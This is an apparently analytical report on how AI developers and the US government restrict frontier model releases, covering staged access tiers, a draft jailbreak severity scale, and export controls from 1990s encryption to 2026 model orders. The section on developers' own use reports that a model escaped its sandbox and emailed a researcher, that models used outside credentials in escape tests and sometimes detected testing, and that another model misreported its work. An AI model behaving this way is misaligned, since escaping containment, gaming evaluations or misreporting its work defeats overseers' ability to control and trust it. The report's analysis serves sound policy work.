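When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access later to Daybreak Blue, its tier for defenders.

The public version also varies from user to user. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This spares most customers some mistaken refusals, but it depends on OpenAI identifying the right accounts.

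OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and could interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It said a ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software would stop. That could be a serious problem for a business that runs such tasks overnight.

By November OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of vetted customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model. OpenAI said it outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra did not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic could give the public more of Mythos's abilities by loosening Fable's classifiers, but OpenAI could not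 give the public the abilities of GPT-6 Cyber even by removing all of Astra's cybersecurity safeguards.

Thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but some researchers complain that the limits on the Blue tier put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, while defenders have to work with whatever OpenAI permits. This complaint is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well.

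Google widened access to Gemini 4 Argon much faster. On 30 September it released the model to a small group that included governments and members of its Fairwind Program for trusted defenders. About two weeks later it opened the model to developers and businesses worldwide and to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Users of the free Gemini service still didn't have access.

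Google used the delay to test the model's protections further, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*. It also kept a separate version for Fairwind members, with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google planned to admit hundreds more partners to the programme, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

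Price still limited access to Argon after the safety restriction ended. The Pro plan cost $20 a month in the United States, and Google planned to double its introductory prices for developers after 30 November. Such pricing is an ordinary commercial decision, but it can leave a model unavailable to many people even after its restricted release ends.

### Reasons to widen access

A developer might widen access because defenders have repaired enough flaws, its safeguards have passed tests, rivals offer the same abilities, or a deadline has passed. The three developers mostly relied on their safeguards.

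| Reason | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders have made repairs | An aim, but no stated target | An aim, but no stated target | An aim, but no stated target |
| Safeguards are ready | Stated in April | Stated in August | More testing before the wider release |
| Rivals have caught up | Part of the rules for Fable 5's classifiers | Not stated as a condition | Not stated as a condition |
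| A deadline has passed | No fixed date | No fixed date | No fixed date |

#### Repairs

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises trusted partners "a critical head start", and Anthropic had a similar aim for Project Glasswing. But neither company said how many flaws defenders should repair before it widened access. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, open-source maintainers had only recently begun working through the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Argon's restricted release lasted two weeks, which is less time than most software makers need to repair a flaw.

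A developer can't wait for every flaw to be repaired, but it could wait for repairs to a limited set of important programs. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale with GPT-6 Cyber. The model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, and The Vanguard USA reports that the flaws OpenAI used to demonstrate the model had all been patched.

#### Safeguards

OpenAI's condition for releasing Astra was much like Anthropic's for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it would expand testing and security before any release, and slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. This is a sensible condition for a public release because it addresses what the public will be able to do with the model.

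The developer decides when its own safeguards are good enough to widen access, and it earns more once access widens. By contrast, the botulinum embargo was to end when an antitoxin worked, which another laboratory with the toxin could have checked. A developer could make its condition nearly as clear by announcing in advance who will test the safeguards, how long the testers will have and how serious a jailbreak would delay the release.

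#### Rivals

GPT-2's staged release ended after others had built similar models and OpenAI had found little sign of misuse. In 2026, none of the three developers made the existence of an equally capable rival a general condition for widening access. But Anthropic did consider what other models could do when it decided which flaws Fable 5 could look for. Its July rules blocked requests to find flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, and placed flaws within those models' reach in the low-risk group.

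This rule applies the idea of marginal risk to individual requests. It could lead to a race to the bottom, in which one careless release gives every other developer a reason to relax its safeguards. The developer also has to check that the rival has the same ability, because a model can match another at finding flaws and still be much worse at exploiting them, as the argument over Mythos Preview showed.

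#### Deadlines

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it had no clear timetable for expanding access to more vetted users. Two days before Astra's public release began, OpenAI still wouldn't give Fried a specific date for it. In May, Anthropic correctly forecast that it would release Mythos-level models within weeks, but it did not promise to release them whether or not the safeguards worked.

A review deadline would be safer than a fixed release date. The developer would have to review the restriction by a certain date and publish its reasons for keeping or ending it. Users would know when to expect a decision, and the developer would not have to release a model it still considered unsafe.

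### Pulling access back

Closing an account or tightening a classifier harms honest users less than switching off the whole model, so a developer should build these measures before it needs them. When an order in June barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

The new classifier in July was a milder form of withdrawal. Fable 5 became more likely to refuse harmless programming requests, but customers could still use it for most of their work. Anthropic loosened the restriction in September. A developer can therefore narrow access after widening it, and widen it again later, provided that it can change the safeguards quickly.

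Withdrawing a model comes too late if someone has already trained another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. According to Anthropic, distillers work on an industrial scale, sometimes with thousands of fake accounts, and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The company says the techniques in Fable 5.2 reduce the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Even if this is right, distillers could partly make up for the loss by opening more accounts or taking longer.

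A model also becomes harder to withdraw once businesses depend on it. Removing an ability from a few hundred testers will annoy them, but removing it from millions of customers may break products built on the model. This favours widening access in steps, with enough time between them to notice misuse.

Developers have said less about what would make them withdraw a model than about what would make them release one. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. That is a very high threshold, and the protections need not include withdrawing the model.

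### Rating jailbreaks

To respond proportionately, a developer needs to know how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners after the Amazon report. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, scores four things:

1. Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.
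2. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

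Because the scores are added, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere has the same total as one that scores 1 on everything, even though the first might give an expert a devastating new weapon. Assessors can therefore raise the final level, for example if a jailbreak reveals a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it below the calculated level.

#### Comparison with software flaws

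Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on it. The two have similar bands, from none to critical, but measure severity differently.

| | CVSS | CJS |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A flaw in software | A way past a model's safeguards |
| Scale | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
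| Main question | How easily can an attacker use the flaw, and how much damage could it do? | How much new help does the attacker get, and how soon could it cause harm? |
| Effect of other tools | The base score doesn't fall because attackers have other ways in | The score falls if other tools offer the same help |
| Change over time | The base score normally stays the same, though optional scores can reflect new threats | The score can change as other tools improve or the technique becomes public |

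Anthropic illustrates the last difference with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used program for recording what software does. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

This measures added danger better than a fixed score, but it leaves more room for dispute because someone has to choose which tools to compare the model with and how skilled an attacker to assume. According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak, weaker models could do the same things, which suggests a capability gain at or near zero. A government that was less sure about the comparison could reasonably score the gain higher.

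Developers also benefit from low scores for their own products. Involving several companies should help, although they share an interest in avoiding burdensome rules. Independent assessors could score the same jailbreak separately and publish their reasons when they disagree. They would have to leave out the technique, since publishing it would make it easier to find.

#### Progress so far

In July, Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. On 1 September it used language similar to the scale's when it reported finding no "critical-severity jailbreak" of Fable 5.1's safeguards. The same day, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. OpenAI did not name CJS, so the companies may have been working on the same scale or a related one.

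Agreeing on the scores would not settle what each level requires. CJS-3 could require a new classifier within a week at one company and an immediate suspension at another. Software has the same problem, because a CVSS score rates a flaw's severity but doesn't oblige a company to install the patch by a particular date.

### The developer's own use

Rules about release usually don't limit a developer's own use of a model, although a model can misbehave before anyone outside the company has access. During internal testing, Mythos Preview broke out of its closed environment and emailed a researcher to confirm its escape, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026).

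Anthropic has since reported much better behaviour. It tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. The models could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping the environment. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside it in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But the newer model suspected more often that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

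OpenAI's rules cover more of this risk because its framework requires protections during the development of a Critical model. An Astra-class model must pass an evaluation of its behaviour before staff can use it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI temporarily stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says its stricter standards for research have been expensive and caused delays.

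Internal use also gives the developer a commercial advantage over the customers it turns away. RTTNews' *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026) reports that thousands of Google employees have used Argon. Google says the model increased the amount of code its teams submitted with AI agents by more than 35%. A developer can honestly describe a model as too risky for the public while using it to build its next model.

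## Restricting by law: export controls on encryption and hacking tools

In most of the cases so far, the people who held a dangerous finding or tool decided whether to restrict it. Governments can also impose restrictions, and American officials have often used export controls to do so. They applied them to encryption in the 1990s, to hacking tools in the 2010s and, with little practical effect, to the weights of AI models in 2025. Export controls are better suited to machines and materials that have to be physically shipped than to software and model weights, which can cross a border in seconds.

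### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", a legal term for the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company that wants to send something abroad has to answer four questions:

1. Is the item on the control list? Each entry has a code and describes items by technical features, such as the processing power of a chip.
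2. Where is the item going, and who will use it for what? The same machine may need a licence for China but not for Canada. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations, mostly foreign, that exporters may not supply without a licence.
3. Does an exception apply?
4. If not, will BIS grant a licence? Officials can attach conditions. For the most sensitive exports they start from a presumption of denial, so they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.

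The State Department runs a stricter system for military items. Both systems cover deemed exports, in which someone shares controlled information, even informally, with a foreign national inside the United States. According to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), an American in Manhattan who shows a Canadian a prompt containing controlled biological information has exported that information to Canada.

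Published information and fundamental research are exempt from export controls. Keeping research secret can remove the exemption, as the H5N1 researchers discovered. A company's confidential test results usually don't qualify.

Changing the control list takes time because BIS has to write and publish a rule. BIS can act within a day by sending an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also an "is informed" letter. The speed is useful in an emergency, but other companies may never see the reasons for a letter and so can't judge whether they could receive one.

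An export control achieves little if buyers can get the same item from another country. Since 1996 governments have tried to prevent this through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 member states, which include Russia but not China, agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items, and each then writes the lists into its own law. Every member has to agree to a change, so a badly worded entry can take years to correct.

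### Encryption, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, American law classed most encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. This made some sense, because armies and spies had been the main users of strong encryption for most of the century. By the early 1990s, banks and software companies also wanted to use it.

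In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. In 1993 US customs officials began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have recalled the copies already abroad.

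In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier's textbook, under the exemption for published information. The book contained the source code of several encryption programs, but Karn would need a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of the exemption. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

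Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it. The State Department said he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. The trial judge ruled that source code is speech and that requiring official permission to publish it was unconstitutional. In May 1999 an appeal panel agreed by two votes to one. The full appeal court then decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place, so Bernstein got most of what he wanted without a binding appeal ruling.

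#### Weaker versions for foreign customers

Companies couldn't rely on volunteers with scanners, so they weakened the products they sold abroad, most simply by shortening the key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each bit removed halves the work for an attacker who tries them all.

| From | What companies could readily export | Possible keys | Public demonstration of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
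| 1992 | 40-bit encryption | About 1.1 trillion | 8 days, in August 1995 |
| End of 1996 | 56-bit encryption, if the company promised to build in key recovery | About 72 quadrillion | 56 hours, in July 1998 |
| End of 1998 | 56-bit encryption without that promise | About 72 quadrillion | 22 hours, in January 1999 |
| January 2000 | Any key length, after a technical review | No limit | None for a sound 128-bit method |

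Netscape sold Americans a web browser with 128-bit encryption and gave most foreigners a 40-bit version. In 1995, a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version with about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. The international version of IBM's Lotus Notes had a 64-bit key, but it sent 24 of those bits with each message in a form that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could read. The NSA therefore had to guess only 40 bits, which made its task about 17 million times easier than another attacker's.

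The 1996 reform moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Its key recovery condition meant that somebody would keep a spare key that officials could obtain with legal authority. Industry disliked the condition, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product to which the American government might get a key. By the end of 1998 the government had dropped the requirement for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified officials.

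#### The case for the controls

The NSA's job is to read foreign communications, and the FBI feared that criminals would use encryption to defeat wiretaps. Officials knew a determined spy could get PGP. Their better argument was that most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak defaults in popular American products would keep much foreign traffic readable.

The controls worked for several years. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee of the National Research Council accepted that they had helped to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad, but found that they had also reduced the choice of strong products in the United States, since some companies preferred to sell one weak version everywhere. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually. How much useful intelligence the delay produced is still secret, so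 outsiders can't weigh it against the reduced choice of strong products.

Foreign competitors gradually undermined the policy. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. By then the controls were mainly costing American companies sales.

#### FREAK and Logjam

The controls continued to weaken security long after they ended. Web servers had supported "export-grade" encryption so that they could connect to foreign browsers, and many administrators never turned it off. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker positioned between a user and a website changed the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys work differently from the keys in the table and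 must be far longer to be safe. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could then break it in several hours with about $100 of rented computing.

A University of Michigan scan found that when the researchers announced the attack, it threatened 36.7% of websites with certificates that browsers trusted, including the NSA's public website.

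Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It weakened a different method of agreeing on keys and required no browser bug. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number in their calculations. After a week of preparatory work on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

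These percentages measure exposure to attack. An attacker still had to get between the user and the website, and nobody has shown that criminals did so on a large scale. The officials who cleared 40-bit encryption for export in 1992 did not plan to leave American websites vulnerable in 2015, but deliberately weakened software stays in use for as long as other systems have to remain compatible with it.

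### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

By 2012 researchers had found commercial spyware made by European companies on the devices of dissidents in several countries, including Bahrain and Morocco. Britain proposed an export control, and in December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their list.

The new entries defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The software itself remained uncontrolled, partly so that a traveller with an infected phone would not need an export licence.

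This describes spyware well, but it describes ordinary exploits equally well. A security researcher who reports a serious flaw often sends the vendor a working exploit and explains how it gets past the program's defences, and that explanation closely resembled controlled technology.

In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule to put the entries into American law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS planned to refuse licences by default for products with zero-day exploits. BIS received nearly 300 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff and the researchers who report flaws to it live all over the world. Conversations between an American engineer and a foreign colleague in the same building could also have counted as exports.

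Because published information was exempt, a researcher could have posted an exploit on the open internet without a licence, but might have needed one to report it privately to a vendor in another country. This would have penalised coordinated disclosure and favoured the public release it was meant to replace. Even without an American rule, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of uncertainty about Japan's version of the controls.

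The entries also did not reliably stop the companies they were aimed at, because officials could still approve exports. Italy applied them to Hacking Team, a spyware maker in Milan, but then gave it a general licence covering many countries. Italian officials withdrew the licence only in 2016, after the company's leaked internal emails showed who its customers were.

The United States dropped the draft and reopened negotiations. Members agreed to only small changes in 2016. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also replaced the vague phrase about communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes spyware better than it describes a researcher's test.

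BIS published its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original entry. The rule took effect in March 2022. It has a broad exception for cybersecurity products, with tighter limits for governments and some other customers in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters lose the exception if they know or have reason to know that the customer will break into systems without the owner's permission.

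In November 2021 the Commerce Department also put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on the Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply it. Because the listing named a company, officials didn't have to define the kind of code they wanted to restrict. But a listing can't cover a spyware maker that nobody has identified yet, and a listed company can reopen under another name.

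### Model weights, 2025 to 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It mainly concerned chips but also put some model weights on the control list for the first time, under the code 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the entry covered models whose training had taken at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total. BIS did not think any existing model met the conditions but expected some would soon.

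The entry left out three groups of models:

- models whose weights the developer had published
- closed models built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher
- closed models that had taken less computing to train than the most powerful published model

The last exclusion is a test of marginal risk written into law, but BIS measured a model's strength by the amount of computing used to train it, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The threshold's advantage is that developers can calculate the amount of computing before training begins, without testing anything.

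Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, with a presumption of denial outside a small group of allies. The entry also covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to American export controls. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that a Chinese company could have needed BIS's permission to give its own model to another company in China. American officials would probably have struggled to detect or stop such a transfer.

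The Biden administration's reasons for controlling exports of AI models and chips included the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Industry objected mostly to the limits on chips, and the head of a leading trade group urged the incoming Trump administration to withdraw the whole rule.

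BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, so there is no record of how the weights control would have worked. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department called the old rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and said that it would not return to it.

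BIS formally removed the weights entry on 19 November 2026. The rule that replaced the framework focuses on chips and puts no similar control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of remote computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also need a licence if another customer uses the computing power to train or supply models for those companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The American government has therefore returned to restricting the means of making a powerful model. It has no general rule on exporting the finished weights, although BIS can still restrict a developer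 by letter.

### Is remote access an export?

Someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights, so it is hard to say whether the developer has exported anything.

BIS traditionally held that providing computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology, according to earlier advice quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that cloud companies have relied on this view for nearly twenty years.

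The rules on deemed exports support the same answer. They apply when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Harvard Law Review compares this with the treatment of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation is a similarly indirect way to obtain a model's technology, so it would be odd to treat every conversation with the model as a release of that technology.

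There are two counterarguments. First, distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code, which would weaken the comparison. Second, Rozenshtein notes that the legal definition of controlled technology arguably covers an answer containing information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would justify controls on particular answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if the developer's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers.

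#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered changing the law to settle the question. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate not only the export of controlled items but also remote access to them, with licences and penalties for such access. Its supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

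The bill's wording goes further than that. The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column, accepts that the chip loophole is real but objects to giving the Commerce Department such broad power over cloud services. It argues that officials should be strictest about transfers of lasting capability, such as model weights, and should normally allow ordinary use of a monitored service. The distinction is useful because a company that rents thousands of chips can train a model and keep it, whereas someone using a hosted model gets only its answers.

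In mid-November the bill had still not passed the Senate. BIS had supported it, apparently assuming that it needed new powers, but issued the November rule on chips without them. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports every part of the rule, so a court may have to decide.

Congress may settle part of the matter first. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. Because the remote-access provisions concern chips, a foreign customer's access to a hosted model would remain legally uncertain even if they became law.

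### Copies, substitutes and defenders

How well an export control works seems to depend largely on how easily people can copy the item, whether anyone abroad already makes an equivalent, and whether the legal definition also restricts defenders. These factors differ between model weights and hosted access, so a rule that suits one may not suit the other.

#### Copies

The encryption controls had almost no effect on PGP, which anyone could copy, but they shaped Netscape's browser for years because Netscape was an American company with products to sell and much to lose by breaking the law. A control on model weights would likewise stop a developer from installing its model in a foreign data centre or selling a copy to a foreign government without a licence. It would not stop theft, and one successful theft could make it useless, so its effectiveness depends on the developer's security.

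The exemption for published information causes a bigger problem. Under the 2025 rule, a developer would have needed a licence to put closed weights on a well-guarded server in most countries, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download. Phil Karn met a similar inconsistency when he was free to export a book containing encryption code but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk.

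A government could try to close this gap by licensing publication, but it might then face Bernstein's argument. The appeal judges in his case reasoned that programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, and they limited their ruling to source code. Nobody reads billions of model weights that way, so a court might well treat them differently.

If a developer knows who its customers are, it can cut off their hosted access, so a control on access is much easier to enforce than a control on weights. However, the legal authority to control access is weaker, because American export law applies most clearly to weights, which are harder to get back once released.

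#### Substitutes

The encryption controls delayed ordinary users' access to strong encryption for several years. Foreign products existed, but American companies dominated the market for browsers and office software, and people kept using their products largely out of habit. Controls on AI models would cause a shorter delay. In July 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. An export control on weights could protect a lead of that size, but it couldn't stop foreign developers from catching up on their own.

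Customers of a hosted model can switch even faster, because many can move to a competitor by changing a few lines of code. The ease of switching matters little if the purpose is to keep one exceptional ability, such as writing exploits, from criminals for a few months, but it becomes a serious problem if officials cut off everything the model can do. A company in an allied country that loses its coding assistant overnight may move to a Chinese model and stay there, much as foreign buyers of encryption turned to local products in the 1990s.

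#### Defenders

The intrusion-software entry defined the code it covered by what the code did, and defenders' code does the same things. A threshold based on the amount of computing avoids this mistake because it doesn't mention cybersecurity. But it still restricts defenders, since a developer's foreign employees may need to work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warns that a strict control could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair a model's safeguards.

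An export control on dangerous answers from hosted models would also apply to the people who test for those answers. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign, and Bloomfield and colleagues explain that showing them a model's worst answers may already require a licence, which can take a month or more. Developers often finish such tests in weeks, so they can leave out the foreign experts, delay the release or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to cover this work.

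Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep the controls, partly because a developer that might be liable for exporting dangerous information has a good reason to test its model before release. They propose an exception for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for the government to inspect.

A similar exception could cover foreign security teams that use a hosted model to fix their own software. Officials would have to define it by what users do and whether they have permission, as BIS eventually did for hacking tools in 2021. A rule based on nationality would be simpler to write, but it would exclude a British official testing a model for dangerous abilities while letting an American criminal use it.

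## The 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried two ways of controlling the release of AI models. On 2 June President Trump invited developers to show officials their strongest models before releasing them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

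### The voluntary review

The announcement of Mythos Preview in April began the process that led to Executive Order 14409, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for*. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*. A draft from May would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allows 30 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Most of the text barely changed from a draft Politico published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026).

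Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works like this:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
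3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

A review that takes the full 30 days delays defenders as well as the public, because partners get the model only after it ends. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview through such a review, the first partners might have started looking for flaws a month later. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because it misreported its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

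By its terms, Trump's order doesn't authorize the government to require developers to get a licence or permission before releasing a model. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly can't sue under the order.

### What the agencies built

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the help of other agencies. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together. It is meant to stop companies from scanning the same program twice, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which ones engineers should fix first. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), a White House official told reporters that a team from industry and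 government was already doing this work, but officials would not name the companies involved.

These are real problems, since maintainers were already receiving duplicate reports and more reports than they could handle. But the government planned to use its "existing authorities and resources", according to the announcement carried in EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. Coordination can help a volunteer decide which of 40 reports to read first, but it doesn't pay the volunteer to write the patch. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, although they expected some help with setting priorities.

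The announcement also did not address questions that had taken decades to settle in vulnerability disclosure. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* points out that nobody had said how long the participants would keep a flaw secret, or whether a software company could warn its own customers. A 2015 law gave legal protection to companies that shared information, but National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned at the time that Congress had authorised the main protections only until 30 September.

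The review framework was ready by the beginning of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this without describing the contents. The administration kept the document secret, but some details leaked to Axios. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises the Axios report, in which three sources say that officials review closed models in secure environments, that the developer's own employees can make only limited use of a model during the 30 days, and that open-source models are exempt.

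If the leak is right, the exemption leaves the same gap as the 2025 rule on model weights. Officials would examine models that their developers can switch off, but not those that nobody can withdraw after release.

Large companies have read the rules, but the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company planning a closed model would have to guess whether it needed a review and how long to allow for one. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the rules to be published in September.

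It is also hard to know how often developers use the process. CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say in September that the company had submitted Astra and found the review "productive".

### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on Tuesday 9 June. Within three days, officials learned of a report that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

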